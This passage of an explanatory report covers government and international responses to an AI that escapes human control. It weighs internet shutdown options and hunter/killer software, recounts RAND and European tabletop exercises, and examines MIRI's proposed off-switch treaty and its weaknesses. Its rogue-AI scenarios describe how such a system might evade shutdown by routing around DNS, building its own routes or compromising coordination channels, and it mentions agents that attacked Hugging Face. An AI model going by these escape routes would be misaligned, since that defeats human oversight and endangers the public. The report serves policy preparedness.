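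A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from spreading further and coordinating its copies, but it would leave the computers intact and the existing copies running.

| Target | What a shutdown would involve | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | The largest network operators stop telling other networks how to reach them | Most of them are probably outside the United States; the AI might set up its own routes |
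| Domain names | The 12 organizations that run the internet's central address directory switch it off | Three are abroad; stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day; the AI could use numerical addresses |
| Physical connections | Workers disconnect the buildings where networks meet, and undersea cables | There are over 1,000 such buildings and about 600 cables, as well as satellites and private links |

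Switching off the domain name system might be the most practical of these options, but Vermeer called that system "a solution to a human problem", which a capable AI might not need. Any effective shutdown would disrupt banking, emergency services and industrial controls. People would also have to remove the AI from infected machines without using the internet to coordinate.

The last option is to send specialized software after the AI. Vermeer described "digital vermin", which would copy themselves onto the same machines and use up the AI's computing power, and "hunter/killer AI", which would find and delete the AI's copies. In principle this software could follow the AI anywhere, and it would do less damage than the other options. But it would have to break into other people's computers, and its makers could lose control of it too. Restricting a hunter enough to make it safe might also leave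 it unable to win. Its main advantage is that its makers could give it whole data centers to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. Vermeer thought such software relatively more likely to work, though it is still highly speculative.

Using one of these exits does enormous harm, whereas a successful stop in the earlier calculations only meant losing the system's benefits. If an electromagnetic pulse had a one-in-four chance of working and did a third as much harm as the AI would, using it would make things worse on average, even if everyone was certain of the threat.

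Vermeer concluded that none of the options was likely to be reliable, even in combination, and that prevention was therefore essential. He also thought governments would have better choices if they planned together before a crisis, because many countries could then shut down local systems at the same time.

### Who would declare an emergency

Governments have not agreed on when a loss of control becomes an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response and no consensus on the best warning signs. Gruetzemacher (2026) noted that researchers have written a lot about preventing a loss of control but very little about what to do afterwards.

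The decision to declare an emergency would be particularly hard if control slipped away slowly, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes as more likely than a sudden loss. Corrective measures no longer work at the highest of the five levels on the institute's severity scale, so a government that waited for level 5 before declaring an emergency would be too late to use them.

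In the United States, the decision would probably fall to the president, on the advice of the National Security Council. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour RAND exercises that rehearsed this discussion, with participants playing the council's senior members. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. Participants first faced a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents acting on their own had caused the attack and were spreading worldwide.

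The participants first wanted to know who was responsible, because their response depended on the answer. If China had attacked, they thought they should prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If a rogue AI had attacked, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. They could hardly do both, and a week spent deciding would let the agents spread further. Some precautions made sense either way, such as isolating data centers that the attacker might have taken over.

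They also found that the government had little ability to carry out a shutdown. It didn't know which systems were most at risk and would have to work through the companies that built and operated them, some of which were foreign. Participants wanted a detailed response plan, backups for critical infrastructure, and a private channel to China for this kind of emergency. In one exercise they pointed out that the AI might already have compromised the telephone and internet systems they would use to coordinate.

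European officials have rehearsed a milder crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They were also reluctant to act against a company the state had funded. Then a rival published an equally capable model with open weights, and the officials lost the leverage they had through the first developer.

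Chinese President Xi Jinping called in April 2025 for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). No country appears to have publicly reported a drill in which it practiced shutting down real systems to stop a rogue AI.

Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have also privately worked through what would follow a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Much of this planning concerns the political reaction and focuses on educating members of Congress. Many industry insiders told Curi in October that they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

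Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends drafting international agreements for particular kinds of crisis in advance, because improvising them would take too long.

### The proposal for an international off switch

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants governments to build the means to halt AI development before they need it. It expects that building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, with present methods would probably cause human extinction. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses "off switch" for the equipment, laws and institutions that would let humanity stop dangerous AI projects. Building them could take years. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sets out the technical measures needed.

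MIRI's proposed off switch would give governments the ability to impose strict limits if they chose to, which is less drastic than the name suggests. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told Canadian members of parliament that an off switch "doesn't mean it would shut down all AI development", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

MIRI's draft treaty appears in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead it and try to bring in every other country. It relies on controlling AI chips, which are expensive, specialized and made by only a few companies. Its main steps are:

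1. Governments locate existing AI chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers.
2. Owners move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
3. Inspectors check what the chips in these facilities are doing, and track new chips from the factory onwards.
4. Training that uses more than 10²² operations needs approval and monitoring. Training that uses more than 10²⁴ is banned.
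5. Governments restrict research into more capable general-purpose AI and into methods that would help people evade the limits.

The second limit is strict. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss took about five times as much training.

The draft uses these fixed numbers to trigger a stop, so a project would have to stop before it had harmed anyone. Under the agreement, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an international technical body could also pause an approved training run if it found something alarming, and the body's director could tighten the limits for up to 30 days without asking the US and Chinese governments. MIRI accepts that a disaster may be what first persuades countries to halt, but warns that a smaller disaster might not come before a fatal one.

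The agreement would do little about existing models. Running Kimi K3 takes about 18 chips, each with as much memory as an H100, so its private users would have to move their chips into a monitored facility. GLM-5.3 needs only three, so people could keep running it anywhere. Scher and colleagues want to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because governments would otherwise have to control the use as well as the training of models, which would be far more intrusive.

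### How quickly a country could break the agreement

Verification has to detect secret projects. Scher and colleagues doubted that large secret AI facilities existed in 2025, but thought governments might build them later. Since the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips, both would use their own intelligence services alongside the shared inspections.

An open violation raises a different problem because it could happen quickly. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that, 16 chips need about five years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. A data center with 100,000 H100s needs about seven hours, and could reach 10²⁶ in 29 days.

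Inspectors at the site would notice a violation at once, but they could not force a government to switch off its own data center. The draft gives a country five days to respond to an inquiry. In that time, the data center could exceed the limit 17 times over, with more computing than anyone used for a single model before GPT-4. Most of the delay in stopping it would come from deciding on a response and carrying it out.

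Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. If countries dismantled their chips and chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but everyone would lose the AI services that run on those chips. The draft keeps the chips and relies on the threat of enforcement, which begins with sanctions. As a last resort, it allows targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence.

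### What each year of delay does

The computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year, according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use. A fixed limit on chips therefore allows more capable models every year. To block the same abilities as a limit of 16 H100s does at the start, the limit after t years would have to be

16 / 3ᵗ

chips. That is about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. The draft came out in November 2025, so on this trend the limit should already have fallen to about five. An H100 is roughly three to ten times as powerful as an ordinary home computer, so after about four years the limit would reach computers in people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

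The ban on research is meant to stop this decline in the computing needed. Without the ban, the decline could also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, which equals nearly two years of progress at once. Inspectors can plan for a steady decline, but another jump like that could make their limits obsolete before they knew about it.

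Manufacturers keep selling chips, so there are more to find each year. MIRI warns that tracking them will become much less promising if chip production spreads to more companies and countries.

Chinese developers have also become quicker to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In November 2026, Moonshot did so in 64 days. Even a joint US–Chinese halt might gain only a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere.

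### Power, mistakes and lost benefits

Governments could abuse a system that centralizes AI chips and keeps track of researchers. The United States and China would also run the agreement at first, so other countries would be bound by limits they could not change. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might give one to ten people unmatched power. They suggest narrow legal powers, public reporting and control by several countries. Their comparison is persuasive to people who expect superintelligence soon, but others will compare the agreement with ordinary life and may see a large new surveillance system with little to justify it.

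Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have not made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off or when its use would be justified. MIRI's draft answers more of these questions than most proposals, at least for training. A false alarm during training would usually do little harm, because the developer can resume the paused run, but a mistaken attack on a data center could start a war. The draft limits force to emergencies or cases where other measures have failed, and requires the attacker to explain its reasons publicly. However, the council that reviews attacks decides unanimously, and the United States and China would be unlikely to agree if either were the target.

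A halt lasting decades would also mean giving up many benefits. Scher and colleagues admit that it would hurt industry and financial markets and end the American lead in AI. They would let people keep using existing models and allow specialized systems for uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. These exceptions would preserve much of AI's present value, but not what more capable general models might discover. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction outweighs these losses. They say a shorter pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but might not give researchers enough time to learn how to control superintelligence.

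### Whether an AI is likely to escape at all

Critics can fairly say that these plans address something that has never happened. Vermeer's scenario requires an AI that can affect the physical world, survive without human maintainers and pursue goals that threaten people on a large scale. The agents that attacked Hugging Face stopped when their runs ended. Experts disagree widely about the risk. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most put the chance below 10%.

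MIRI replies that people can support an off switch without sharing its fears, because the same monitoring would help against terrorists and reduce the risk of war. It thinks few would dispute that humanity should be able to halt a potentially catastrophic technology. But many who agree in principle may still object to the cost of finding and inspecting the world's AI chips.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist. Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have proposed bans on superintelligence (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). The American bill would also create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). In September, the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super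 intelligences*). The quotation in Hale's title expresses a common worry that a country acting alone would give up AI's benefits and still face the danger from abroad.

MIRI therefore proposes starting with smaller steps. The United States and China would track their own chips, promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and then set up secure channels between senior officials. RAND's participants also wanted such a channel, which would cost very little compared with the full agreement. It would help in any serious AI incident, including one in which each government at first suspected the other.
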